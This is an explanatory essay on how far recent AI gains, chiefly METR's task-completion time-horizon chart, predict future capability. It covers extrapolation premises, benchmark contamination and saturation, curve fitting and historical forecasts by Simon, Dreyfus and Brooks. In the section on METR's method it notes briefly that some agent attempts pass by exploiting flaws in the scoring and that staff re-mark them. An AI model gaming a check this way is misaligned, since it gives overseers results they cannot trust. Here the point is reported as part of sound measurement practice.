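# How reliably do recent improvements in AI predict future capability?

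## How does a recent improvement become a forecast?

One way to forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is to measure how fast AI systems have been improving, project that rate forward, and estimate when they will reach a given level of ability. AI companies, investors, governments and independent researchers all do this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the RAND research organisation, also covers expert surveys, prediction markets, and models that start from the supply of computing power. A rising line on a chart is the easiest evidence to show a newcomer, and one such chart has had an unusual public effect.

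In March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, began plotting the length of software tasks that the leading models can complete, and the line has climbed steeply. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the chart helped set off calls to slow AI development, and the *New York Times* has compared it to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

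To get from a chart of past results to a claim about 2028, a reader has to supply some premises. Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. AI systems have achieved certain scores on certain tasks, and those scores show what the systems are capable of.
2. The capabilities of systems from different dates form a trend.
3. The trend will continue.
4. Some point further along it amounts to a milestone, such as an AI that can do a month's work.

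People rarely write down all four premises. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* put progress at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, at roughly twice its earlier speed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, commented that on "a naive extrapolation" full recursive self-improvement, in which AI runs the research that produces better AI, might be less than a year away. He makes the whole argument in one sentence, and he is right to call it naive, because any one of the premises could be false while the rest hold.

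### From scores to capability

Researchers can observe an AI system's performance on a given set of tasks, but they must infer its capability, which is what it could do across a wider range of tasks, including ones nobody has yet given it. They usually measure performance with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets them compare systems. One well-known benchmark, Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), covers 57 academic subjects. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored about 43% on it in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Human experts score around 90%.

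Inferring a capability from such a score assumes that a system that solves the test tasks would also solve others like them. This assumption can fail because the test questions may have been in the system's training data. Sarma and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 correctly guessed a missing answer option from MMLU 57% of the time, which is hard to explain if the questions were not in its training data. The test may also be narrower than its name suggests. According to the essay *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, from the blog Second Thoughts, language models were beating people on a reading comprehension benchmark by 2018 but were still useless for most tasks that involve reading.

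Scores can also understate a model's ability, since a capable model does badly if it lacks the right tools or misunderstands the format of the test. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that, before the real test, staff try each model on a small practice set, choose the software that connects it to its tools, and fix spurious failures.

### From capabilities to a trend

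A trend needs measurements from several dates on one scale. The measurements come from frontier models, the most capable ones at a given date. Keeping one scale is difficult because systems eventually score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them, which is called saturation. By 2024, for example, many frontier models scored within a few points of one another in the high 80s on MMLU. When a benchmark saturates, researchers write a harder one, whose scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. *Second Thoughts* points out that someone studying speech-recognition scores in 2013 might have guessed the 2015 scores but could not have foreseen that reading comprehension would take off after 2016.

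METR measured every task in the same unit, the time it takes a person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled professionals on tasks that ranged from about a second to many hours, then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which a curve fitted to its successes and failures predicts that it will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it; METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, not as one long task.

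Drawing a trend line through capability scores assumes that the unit means the same thing at every level. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed METR's data and found that going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains and look the same size on the chart.

A forecast also depends on which data points are chosen. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) contains a chart titled "Projection of AI capabilities", which runs to the end of 2030. Its trend line uses only 10 of the 32 models in METR's data set, those with "gpt" in their names, and only one measure, the 80% time horizon, which METR measures mostly on software tasks. A fuller selection might have given much the same slope, but the chart's title still presents a trend measured mostly on software tasks as a trend in "AI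 capabilities", and few readers would think to question the title of a figure.

### Continuing the line

Three shapes of curve come up again and again in arguments about AI. In exponential growth the doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double, stays constant. If the time horizon is now *H* and the doubling time is *d* months, then after *t* months the horizon is

*H* × 2^(*t*/*d*).

The base-2 logarithm of that expression is log₂ *H* + *t*/*d*, which is a straight line in *t* with slope 1/*d*. Charts of AI progress therefore usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiples, so the gap between 1 and 2 hours is as tall as the gap between 50 and 100. Steady doubling appears as a straight line that bends if the pace changes.

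On a logarithmic scale, superexponential growth bends upward because its doubling time keeps shrinking. Suppose the first doubling takes 6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times (6, 5.4, 4.86 and so on) never add up to more than 60 months, so the curve reaches infinity at five years. Not every superexponential curve does this. An infinite value would be absurd for most quantities but is only odd for time horizons, since, as Kwa and colleagues note, an AI with fully general intelligence could technically have an infinite one.

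A sigmoid, or S-curve, first looks exponential, then slows and levels off. The commonest formula for it is

*L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t*−*m*))),

where *L* is the ceiling, *k* the early growth rate and *m* the date of the inflection point, at which growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down. Long before *m*, the 1 in the denominator is tiny beside the other term, and what remains is practically *L* × e^(*k*(*t*−*m*)), an ordinary exponential. *L* and *m* enter that expression only in combination. A low ceiling close at hand and a high one far away can therefore produce almost the same early data, and this is the root of most disputes over which curve to draw.

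Suppose for now that growth is exponential. In late 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon METR had measured, meaning it succeeded about half the time at software tasks that would take a human engineer about five hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*). A working month is about 167 hours, so a month-long horizon is a little over five doublings away (log₂(167/5) ≈ 5.06).

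How long it takes to reach a month-long horizon depends on the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues estimated 207 days, roughly seven months, from models released between 2019 and early 2025. At that pace, the 5.06 doublings needed would take about 35 months from the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, ending in autumn 2028. After enlarging its set of tasks in January 2026, METR (2026) estimated 130.8 days, or 4.3 months, for models released since 2023. At that pace, the doublings would take about 22 months, ending in autumn 2027. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the trend since 2024 as a tenfold gain each year, which means a doubling about every 3.6 months and a month-long horizon by the middle of 2027.

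The forecasts therefore differ by more than a year solely because they fit different periods. An error in the starting point matters less. If the true horizon in late 2025 were 2.5 hours, the forecast would be later by one doubling time, or four to seven months. Kwa and colleagues did the same calculation with the models of early 2025 and got a central estimate of mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. They say the interval leaves out future changes in the trend and doubts about whether test results carry over to other settings, which account for most of their uncertainty.

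The calculation assumes that whatever produced the doublings will keep producing them at the same rate. Trend extrapolation "assumes continuity", as Sarma and colleagues put it, and cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. Its forecasts can therefore be too low as well as too high. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a best horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. A month after making her forecasts for software engineering, Cotra wrote that they already felt "much too conservative".

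Other measures of progress can be extrapolated in a similar way. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined many benchmarks into one capability score, extended its trend to October 2028 and translated the result into a time horizon of 17 weeks. They too called their extrapolation "naive", and their 95% interval ran from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

### From a number to a milestone

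Kwa and colleagues chose a one-month horizon partly because new employees start to be useful after about a month, once they have picked up the background their job requires. They also drew on an argument by the researcher Richard Ngo that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people on any task, when those people are given a month to do it, would surpass humans at founding companies and making scientific discoveries. They note that a one-month horizon on software tasks is a weaker capability. Many readers missed this distinction, and Second Thoughts wrote its essay to correct the belief that METR had predicted AI able to replace most workers within five years.

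An AI with a 167-hour time horizon can do a month's work only if several other conditions hold, and some of these require further doublings of the horizon. One such condition is reliability. The 167-hour figure is for 50% success, which would be unacceptable in an employee. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter, so reaching a month at 80% would take another 2 to 2.6 doublings. That adds 14 to 18 months at the slower pace, or 9 to 11 at the faster.

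METR's task timings come mostly from outsiders who know little about the project. On a small set of real repairs to METR's own code, such contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the code's maintainers. If that ratio held for long tasks, which nobody has shown, a job that takes a newcomer 167 hours would take an insider 9 to 33 hours.

The remaining condition is harder to convert into months. METR's tasks are mostly in software and machine learning, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while much paid work has neither. METR has begun to include tasks that call for judgement, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one of the new tasks asked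 models to design evaluations of AI. METR's staff found none of the designs useful. This is only one task, but designing evaluations is a regular part of METR researchers' work.

### Where the disagreement lies

People can regard trends as the best guide available without believing that every premise is secure, because they are comparing trends with the main alternative, expert judgement. Between surveys in 2022 and 2023, the median date at which AI researchers gave even odds of machines outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. A fitted line at least rests on observations that anyone can check. Nguyen and Fithian criticise METR's scale but do not dispute the exponential growth, since release dates play no part in estimating the horizons and the method therefore does not force the points into a line.

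A second group accepts the measurements but doesn't trust a trend line without a theory of what causes it. For example, *METR time horizons now 10x year* takes the trend seriously but forecasts that the pace will drop in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable fraction of spending on compute, presumably because a large share can't grow as fast as a small one. A theory of causes can also give reason to expect acceleration, for example when AI begins to do AI research. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) goes further and disputes that METR's data show exponential growth.

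The third objection is to the first premise. Some researchers hold that AI ability is so uneven, expert in some fields and hopeless in others, that there is no single quantity for the vertical axis to measure. In that case, a benchmark score shows only how well a system did on that benchmark. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tasks a machine can mark. He says that data on how OpenAI's staff use AI show far shorter time horizons, and that the horizons at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If he is right, a better-fitting curve would not help, because it would still be fitted to the wrong quantity.

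## Does early success show that a method will go all the way?

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and linguist, took up machine translation at MIT in the early 1950s and soon became disappointed with it. He came to object more generally to reasoning from early progress, which he called the fallacy of the first step. According to Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023), he held that a machine usually gets from failure to poor performance quite quickly, but has much further to go to reach good performance. People who see a computer do something new, even badly, tend to assume that it will do it well in time.

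Early researchers in machine translation felt close to a working system. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus quotes Bar-Hillel's explanation that they had quickly solved a great many problems, but these were the simplest ones, and the few that remained were very hard. A mechanical dictionary existed by 1954. Over the next ten years, five US government agencies spent about $20 million on the research, but in 1966 a government report found no useful machine translation and no immediate prospect of any.

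### The argument in premises

Dreyfus, who taught at MIT in the 1960s, built Bar-Hillel's remark into a critique of AI that he pursued for more than four decades. The reasoning he objected to goes like this:

1. A method has achieved a small part of some goal.
2. The rest of the goal lies further along the same path.
3. The method will therefore reach the goal if people keep working at it.

Even when an early achievement is real, Dreyfus argued, calling it a first step assumes that a last step lies in the same direction, and people make this assumption without noticing. He later compared this to climbing a hill and expecting to reach the sky by carrying on. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (Dreyfus 2007), he credits his brother with another version, in which the first monkey to climb a tree claims to be making progress towards a flight to the moon.

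The 2007 article also discusses Cog, a humanoid robot that was meant to have speech and hand-eye coordination. The roboticist Rodney Brooks set out to build it with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, after building simple robots that behaved rather like insects. According to Dreyfus, Cog achieved none of its goals and ended up in a museum. Dennett told him that the team had been making progress on every goal, only more slowly than expected. Dreyfus thought Dennett was assuming the point in question, that human intelligence is on a continuum with an insect's, so that a slightly more complicated insect is a little closer to a person.

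Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus had different reasons for doubt. Bar-Hillel thought people solve the easy problems first. If so, progress should slow down, and a good enough chart would show it. Dreyfus thought the goal needs something of a different kind, in which case the chart could rise steadily until the method stops working.

### Simon's ten years

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, addressed the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. His text, which Simon and Newell (1958) published as *Heuristic Problem Solving*, was joint work with Allen Newell. The two had helped to write the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of 52 theorems from a classic work of mathematical logic. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the passage in which Simon gives his grounds for prediction: what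 programs had already done, and "the speed with which research in this field is progressing". Within ten years, he said,

- a computer will hold the world chess title, unless the rules exclude machines;
- a computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem";
- a computer will write music that critics accept "as possessing considerable aesthetic value";
- "most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs", or of qualitative statements.

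A year later Simon and his colleagues wrote that "moderate extrapolation" from existing programs was enough to give computers the problem-solving power they needed. Dreyfus's 1972 book reports that their chess program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960. It also reports that in 1967, the year the predictions fell due, Newell announced he was retiring the General Problem Solver, which was meant to extend the Logic Theorist's approach to problems of every kind. The program filled the computer's memory on all but modest problems, and Newell expected conceptual difficulties to remain even on a larger machine.

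IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years after Simon had predicted it would take ten. The next year the computer scientist William Rapaport wrote to Simon for a reference. In their exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon 1998), Simon called his predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in the same position he would make them again, for the same reasons. That is a fair defence of his claim about what computers would one day do, but the date he gave, which he had derived from the speed of progress, was wrong.

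### One feat and general ability

Simon's generation had a particular reason to care about chess. According to a history of the field quoted by Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation, young researchers in the 1950s and 1960s believed that whoever understood great chess playing would have reached the core of human intellect. However, according to the same history, plenty of brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional, and plenty of brilliant people play chess badly.

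Brooks gives a general explanation of this mistake in a 2017 essay, which the technology blogger Wladawsky-Berger quotes at length. After watching a person perform one task, we are quite good at estimating their competence at others. Brooks uses "competence" to mean much the same as capability. These estimates work because human abilities go together. Someone who can discuss a medical paper can almost certainly also follow a recipe and notice that a story contradicts itself. Machines' abilities go together in different ways or not at all, but we still estimate them as we would a person's and, Brooks writes, "get it wrong all the time."

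In October 1967 Bar-Hillel went to a conference to explain that a computer which plays the first six or seven moves of a chess game well may not play the rest well. The day before, Seymour Papert of MIT had announced that a program by his colleague Richard Greenblatt now played like a talented human with at least two years' experience. Bar-Hillel told the audience that he seemed to have been wrong. Forbes relates that he later went to MIT to play the program. It answered with standard moves, each within about a second, until at the tenth move he deliberately played something that no expert would recommend. The program took a minute and a half and then blundered so badly that he was clearly going to win. Ten good moves from a human opponent would have been decent evidence of skill, but the program could play them without working anything out.

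Predicting a machine's success at one task from its success at another is harder still, because machines and people find different things difficult. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, observed in the 1980s that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or draughts more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so they feel effortless to us although they are very complicated, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard mainly because we are not very good at it. A machine's success at something difficult for people is therefore a poor guide to whether it can do something easy for people.

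Brooks (2026) gives a current example in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. Humanoid robots dance and turn somersaults on video, but engineers have trained those movements for the exact floors and walls shown. Four-year-olds can walk into an unfamiliar house, work the door handles and climb the stairs. Brooks had seen no laboratory demonstration of a home robot that could get through a cluttered house and deal with even one step.

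A single success is better evidence of broader ability in some machines than in others. Deep Blue could only play chess, so its victory was no evidence of skill at translation. A language model trained on a vast range of text has a wide range of skills, and strength in one is some evidence of strength in another. Researchers have to measure how strong that evidence is, because they can't infer it from how skills go together in people.

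### Papert's reply

The same Greenblatt program had already soundly beaten Dreyfus, who had written that no chess program could play "even amateur chess". *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) recounts the game. The memo is abusive in places, but it contains the best early answer to the first-step argument.

Papert mainly accused Dreyfus of treating the failure of one procedure as proof that no procedure could succeed. According to Papert, when Simon and Newell reported a difficulty with a particular program, Dreyfus would declare it an obstacle for all programs. This reasoning reverses the first-step fallacy by inferring permanent failure from an early failure, and it is no more valid.

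He also objected that Dreyfus asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether computers can play chess, when the useful question was how well they could do a task, and on how large a machine. If existing computers were too small for a task, one could ask whether a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity could do it.

His own figures allow a rough answer for chess. A position has about 30 legal moves on average, so looking *n* turns ahead by brute force means examining about 30^*n* sequences. A machine a million times as powerful can look only log(10⁶)/log(30) ≈ 4 turns further. Pruning, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move, can at best double the gain, to about eight. Gains this small would have made pessimism about chess seem reasonable in 1968, but computing power kept doubling, and a machine that relied on enormous search won in 1997.

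Papert sorted the possible barriers to an intelligent robot by their source. Some things are impossible for any finite machine. Other barriers come from the present state of theory, limited money and machine capacity, or a shortage of talented people. Only the first kind would justify saying "never". Papert thought most of the setbacks Dreyfus described came from small, underfunded experiments and from bugs.

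Dreyfus had claimed more than he needed to. In the 1960s he wrote that the boundary of what digital computers could do was "near", and that significant advances in whole areas of intelligent activity would have to wait for a different sort of machine. In 1972 he judged that Greenblatt's program had reached "saturation". Digital computers later passed that boundary in chess and then in translation. Simon's forecast for mathematics took much longer than ten years to come true. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check the many cases in their proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map, but people had devised that proof. AI systems began to find important proofs of their own only in the 2020s.

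Dreyfus nevertheless had a point about the methods of his day. Today's systems for translating text and proving theorems learned from examples, and they owe little to the hand-written rules of the General Problem Solver or the early translation projects. *AI prediction case study 2*, a later assessment of his critique, concluded that computer scientists in 1965 should at least have allowed that he might be partly right, and should have watched for cycles of success, excitement, difficulty and stalling.

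It was also not obvious at the time which early successes were worth backing. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, a simple artificial neural network, as the embryo of a computer that the US Navy expected to walk, talk, see and write. Scaruffi (2018), in *Intelligence is not Artificial*, lists this among the field's exaggerations. But Brooks traces AI's recent successes to the kind of neural networks that researchers had developed by 1960, and descendants of those networks do talk, see and write. An observer choosing between the perceptron and the Logic Theorist in 1958 would have had good reason to choose the Logic Theorist, which was proving theorems.

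### Brooks's dated predictions

Brooks, whose robot Dreyfus had used as an example, has since done more than most sceptics to let others prove him wrong. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and he promised to score them every year until 2050. He wanted to temper expectations that he thought went beyond the evidence.

In 2026 Brooks twice reviewed the predictions he had made on January 1, 2018, and many had held up. He had predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. In 2025 Waymo, the market leader, served five major cities, and it planned to reach ten in 2026. He had also predicted that electric cars would not make up 30% of US car sales before 2027, and in 2025 their share was under 8.5%. Another prediction was that no robot would help elderly people with a range of physical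 tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. In the summer of 2026, Brooks reported in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that nobody had reliably demonstrated even one of these tasks.

By his own assessment, his wrong predictions were mostly too optimistic. He had expected a conversational agent with long-term memory of its conversations to be in use around 2025, but in January 2026 he judged that it had still not arrived. His clearest underestimate was of SpaceX's Falcon 9, which had flown 46 times when he made his list and 582 times eight years later, a growth rate of 38% a year.

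This record makes the sceptical rule look somewhat more reliable than it is, because most of the predictions are that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. Such a prediction comes true even if the thing happens long after that year or never.

Whether a prediction has come true can also depend on definitions. Brooks predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo appears to offer one already. Brooks doesn't count it, because remote staff advise cars that get stuck and gig workers close doors that passengers leave open. The service does depend on the remote staff. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars sent so many requests for confirmation that delays in answering added to the traffic jams. Still, most passengers would probably call the service driverless.

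In 2018 Brooks predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, would emerge between 2023 and 2027 from work already in print. He counts large language models as that thing, though he admits he had no idea it would be them. His timing was very good, and the founding paper had appeared in 2017. But language models are themselves deep learning, a method Brooks had expected to run out and be replaced, and it went much further. His scepticism served him better in predicting how slowly machines would spread through streets and homes than in predicting how far an existing method could go.

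### A first step or a stretch of road

Probability theory gives a way to say how much an early success is worth. The odds that a method will go all the way, after some result, are

odds before × P(result if it will go all the way) / P(result if it will not).

Methods that go all the way normally have early successes, so the strength of an early success as evidence depends mainly on how often dead-end methods start well too. As an invented example, suppose a method has a 10% chance of going all the way, every method that does so starts well, and three in four dead ends also start well. An early success is then very weak evidence, raising the method's chance from 10% to only about 13%.

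Suppose the method then improves tenfold four times, and half of the remaining dead ends drop out each time. The fraction grows by a factor of 16, and the chance rises to about 70%. The later successes rule out far more of the ways the method could have failed than the first one did, even though they may look alike on a chart.

Past gains help predict how far a method will go only if they came from that same method. If researchers switch methods each time one stalls, the gains are evidence that the field is good at finding replacements. That is encouraging, but it is little help in predicting how far the current method will go.

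It also matters how far a method still has to go, even if it is improving exponentially. Brooks points out that quantum computers factored the number 15, which has four binary digits, in 2001 and a 35-digit binary number by late 2024. The size of the number doubled 31 times in 23 years. But the smallest keys in the widely used RSA encryption system have 1,024 binary digits, so reaching them requires another 989 doublings. Brooks says this would take 500 years at that pace, but his own figures give more than 700.

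Even a long record of improvement cannot show where a method will stop improving. *The Mountaineer's Fallacy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines someone who regards climbing Everest as a good start on a trip to the moon. If the climber starts on a one-metre stool, reaching the summit takes about 13 doublings of height and reaching the moon takes about 28, so on a logarithmic chart the climber is nearly halfway there. Nothing in the climber's record shows that the next doubling won't come, and we know it won't because we know about mountains.

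The time horizons of language models also grew by about 13 doublings between GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and a working month is only five doublings further on. The models behind those gains mostly share a method, since all are neural networks that learn by predicting text, although developers have lately added a great deal of reinforcement learning. Nguyen and Fithian found that the later tenfold gains were harder than the earlier ones, which suggests that the remaining doublings may be harder than those already made. Even so, such a long run of improvement in one kind of system is a different sort of evidence from what Simon had in 1957, when he could point to a handful of programs and said himself that successful examples were "still very few".

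## How is the best-known AI trend line made, and how precise is it?

Each point on METR's chart is the time horizon of one AI model. To estimate it, METR times people on a set of tasks, runs the model on those tasks about a thousand times in total, and fits a curve to the results. Errors can enter at every stage, and those that change the slope of the trend line matter far more to a forecaster than those that move all the points up or down together.

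### The tasks and the people who time them

Kwa and colleagues began in 2025 with 170 automatically marked tasks. Sixty-six are single steps of programming work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Another 97, mostly from the HCAST collection, take between a minute and 30 hours. The other 7 are machine-learning research problems from the RE-Bench benchmark, which METR rates at eight hours each. One three-second task is to say which of four files is a shell script, a nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a simulation of molecules, and an eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run thirty times faster.

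The researchers then recruited professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them on the tasks. They collected more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the length is two hours (√(1 × 4)), whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half.

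Thomas Kwa, the paper's lead author, discussed these choices nine months later in a note for METR. Using the ordinary mean would have raised the averages by about 25%. METR ignores failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. But if someone gives up after ten hours, the task would have taken them longer than that, so counting failed attempts would raise the estimated task lengths. Kwa thinks METR's choices were reasonable and that consistency mattered most.

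People often failed the longer tasks. Only 286 of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. When nobody attempts or finishes a task, a researcher estimates its length, sometimes with an expert's help. After METR enlarged its set in January 2026, it had human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimates for the rest, largely because timing people on long tasks is expensive. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR typically collects about four attempts per task, so timing all 31 would take at least 31 × 4 × 8 = 992 hours of skilled work, and if past experience is a guide, about half the attempts would fail.

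Both the timings and the estimates of task length are rough. A March 2026 METR analysis found that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. METR had to infer the true lengths from averages of several people's times. Averaging reduces the error for tasks that several people finished, but each estimated task has only one figure.

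### From runs to a horizon

An AI agent is a model together with software that lets it run code and use other tools. METR has each agent attempt each task six to eight times and marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. Staff also look for attempts that passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and mark those again.

For each model, METR then fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to show how success falls as tasks get longer. The predicted chance of success on a task of length *t* is

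1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

The two numbers *h* and *β* are different for each model, and METR picks the values that make the observed passes and fails most probable. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 1/(1 + 1), so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The steepness of the curve is *β*. A model with a high *β* passes almost everything shorter than *h* and fails almost everything longer, while a low *β* means that success fades slowly. Solving the formula for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*:

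*p*-horizon = *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*).

For 80% success, 1/*p* − 1 is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon when *β* = 1 and a sixteenth when *β* = 0.5.

For example, METR estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes (719 minutes) and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. So (1/4)^(1/*β*) = 70/719 ≈ 0.097. Taking logarithms gives 1/*β* ≈ 1.68, so *β* is about 0.6. With these values, the curve predicts success on about 98% of attempts at one-minute tasks, 82% at one hour, 66% at four hours and 30% at 48 hours. The predicted 20% horizon is about 120 hours. METR has no task longer than 30 hours, so predictions beyond that length depend entirely on the formula.

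A 50% horizon averages over tasks of the same length that differ a great deal in how hard they are for AI, so a model doesn't have a 50% chance of success on each one. According to METR, GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and gives mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that, across 26 models, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task were all passes or all fails, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

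### A constant chance of failure

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve for the same data. He supposed that an agent runs a fixed risk of going wrong in each minute of human work that a task contains. Its chance of success is then

2^(−*t*/*h*),

which halves with every additional *h*, as a radioactive sample does with every half-life. There is no *β*, and the 80% horizon is always *h* × log₂(1.25) ≈ 0.32*h*, or about a third of the 50% horizon. A model with Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon would have an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, more than three times the 70 minutes that METR's curve gives.

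The choice of curve matters even more for work that has to be reliable. The same model's 99% horizon is about 10 minutes under Ord's formula and about 20 seconds under METR's. Neither figure is a measurement, and Kwa writes that measuring a 99% horizon would take roughly 300 varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty, because a few broken tasks would make every model look incapable of 99% success.

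METR's data do not fit well with Ord's rule that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, and for Opus 4.6 the factor is ten. Part of the gap comes from METR's choice of curve. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and a steep logistic curve assigns almost no probability to such failures, so a few of them flatten the whole fitted curve. METR tested the effect by counting every attempt by Opus 4.6 at a task under 15 minutes as a success. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though it was credited with more successes. The 80% horizon was then about a quarter of the 50% one, much closer to Ord's third.

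The rest of the gap may come from the mixture of tasks. METR also fitted a more general curve, 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*), which becomes Ord's when *k* = 1. Its results for Opus 4.6 imply a *k* of about 0.5, so each extra hour of work adds less risk than the hour before. Ord could still be right about each single task. If some tasks are riskier per minute than others, the risky ones account for most of the early failures, and each extra hour adds less risk across the whole set even if the risk within each task is constant. The large share of tasks that a model always passes or always fails suggests such a mixture.

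### The line through the points

METR plots the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The original fit gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues calculated the interval by bootstrapping. They drew tasks and runs at random from their data, with repeats, 10,000 times, and recalculated the doubling time for each draw to see how much it varied. OpenAI's o3 was further above the line than chance would easily explain (*p* = 0.006), an early hint that progress had sped up.

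Time Horizon 1.1, the version of January 2026, used the same method with 228 tasks and new software for running the agents. METR measured 14 models again. The doubling times in days were:

| Models released | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129 to 211) | 131 (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The long-run doubling time barely changed, though METR did not test GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new tasks and had to reuse their old results. The recent pace looked about 20% faster, mostly because the tasks had changed. On the new set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulties. The new doubling time since 2023 lies within the old interval, but that is weak reassurance, because the interval covers how much the estimate might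 vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and most of the tasks were the same.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting. The software had included a penalty on large values of *β*, which made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so a flatter curve drops to 50% at a longer task length and overstates the model's horizon. For a weak model, which fails most of them, the flatter curve crosses 50% too early and understates the horizon. The mistake therefore exaggerated growth. Correcting it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, about a third of a doubling. GPT-4, at about 4 minutes, and Opus 4.6 are about seven and a half doublings apart, so the effect on the trend line's slope was small.

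### Where the tasks run out

METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, so it needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. The strongest models now pass many of its longest tasks, which leaves too few hard ones to estimate the 50% point precisely. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5, the best estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In his METR note, Kwa wrote that he could not tell whether the real figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. METR's new tasks narrowed the interval to about 3 to 12 hours.

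Weeks later, the estimates were imprecise again. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The model's estimated 12 hours was twice the figure for GPT-5.2, released two months before, and that jump did much to create the impression that progress was speeding up. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

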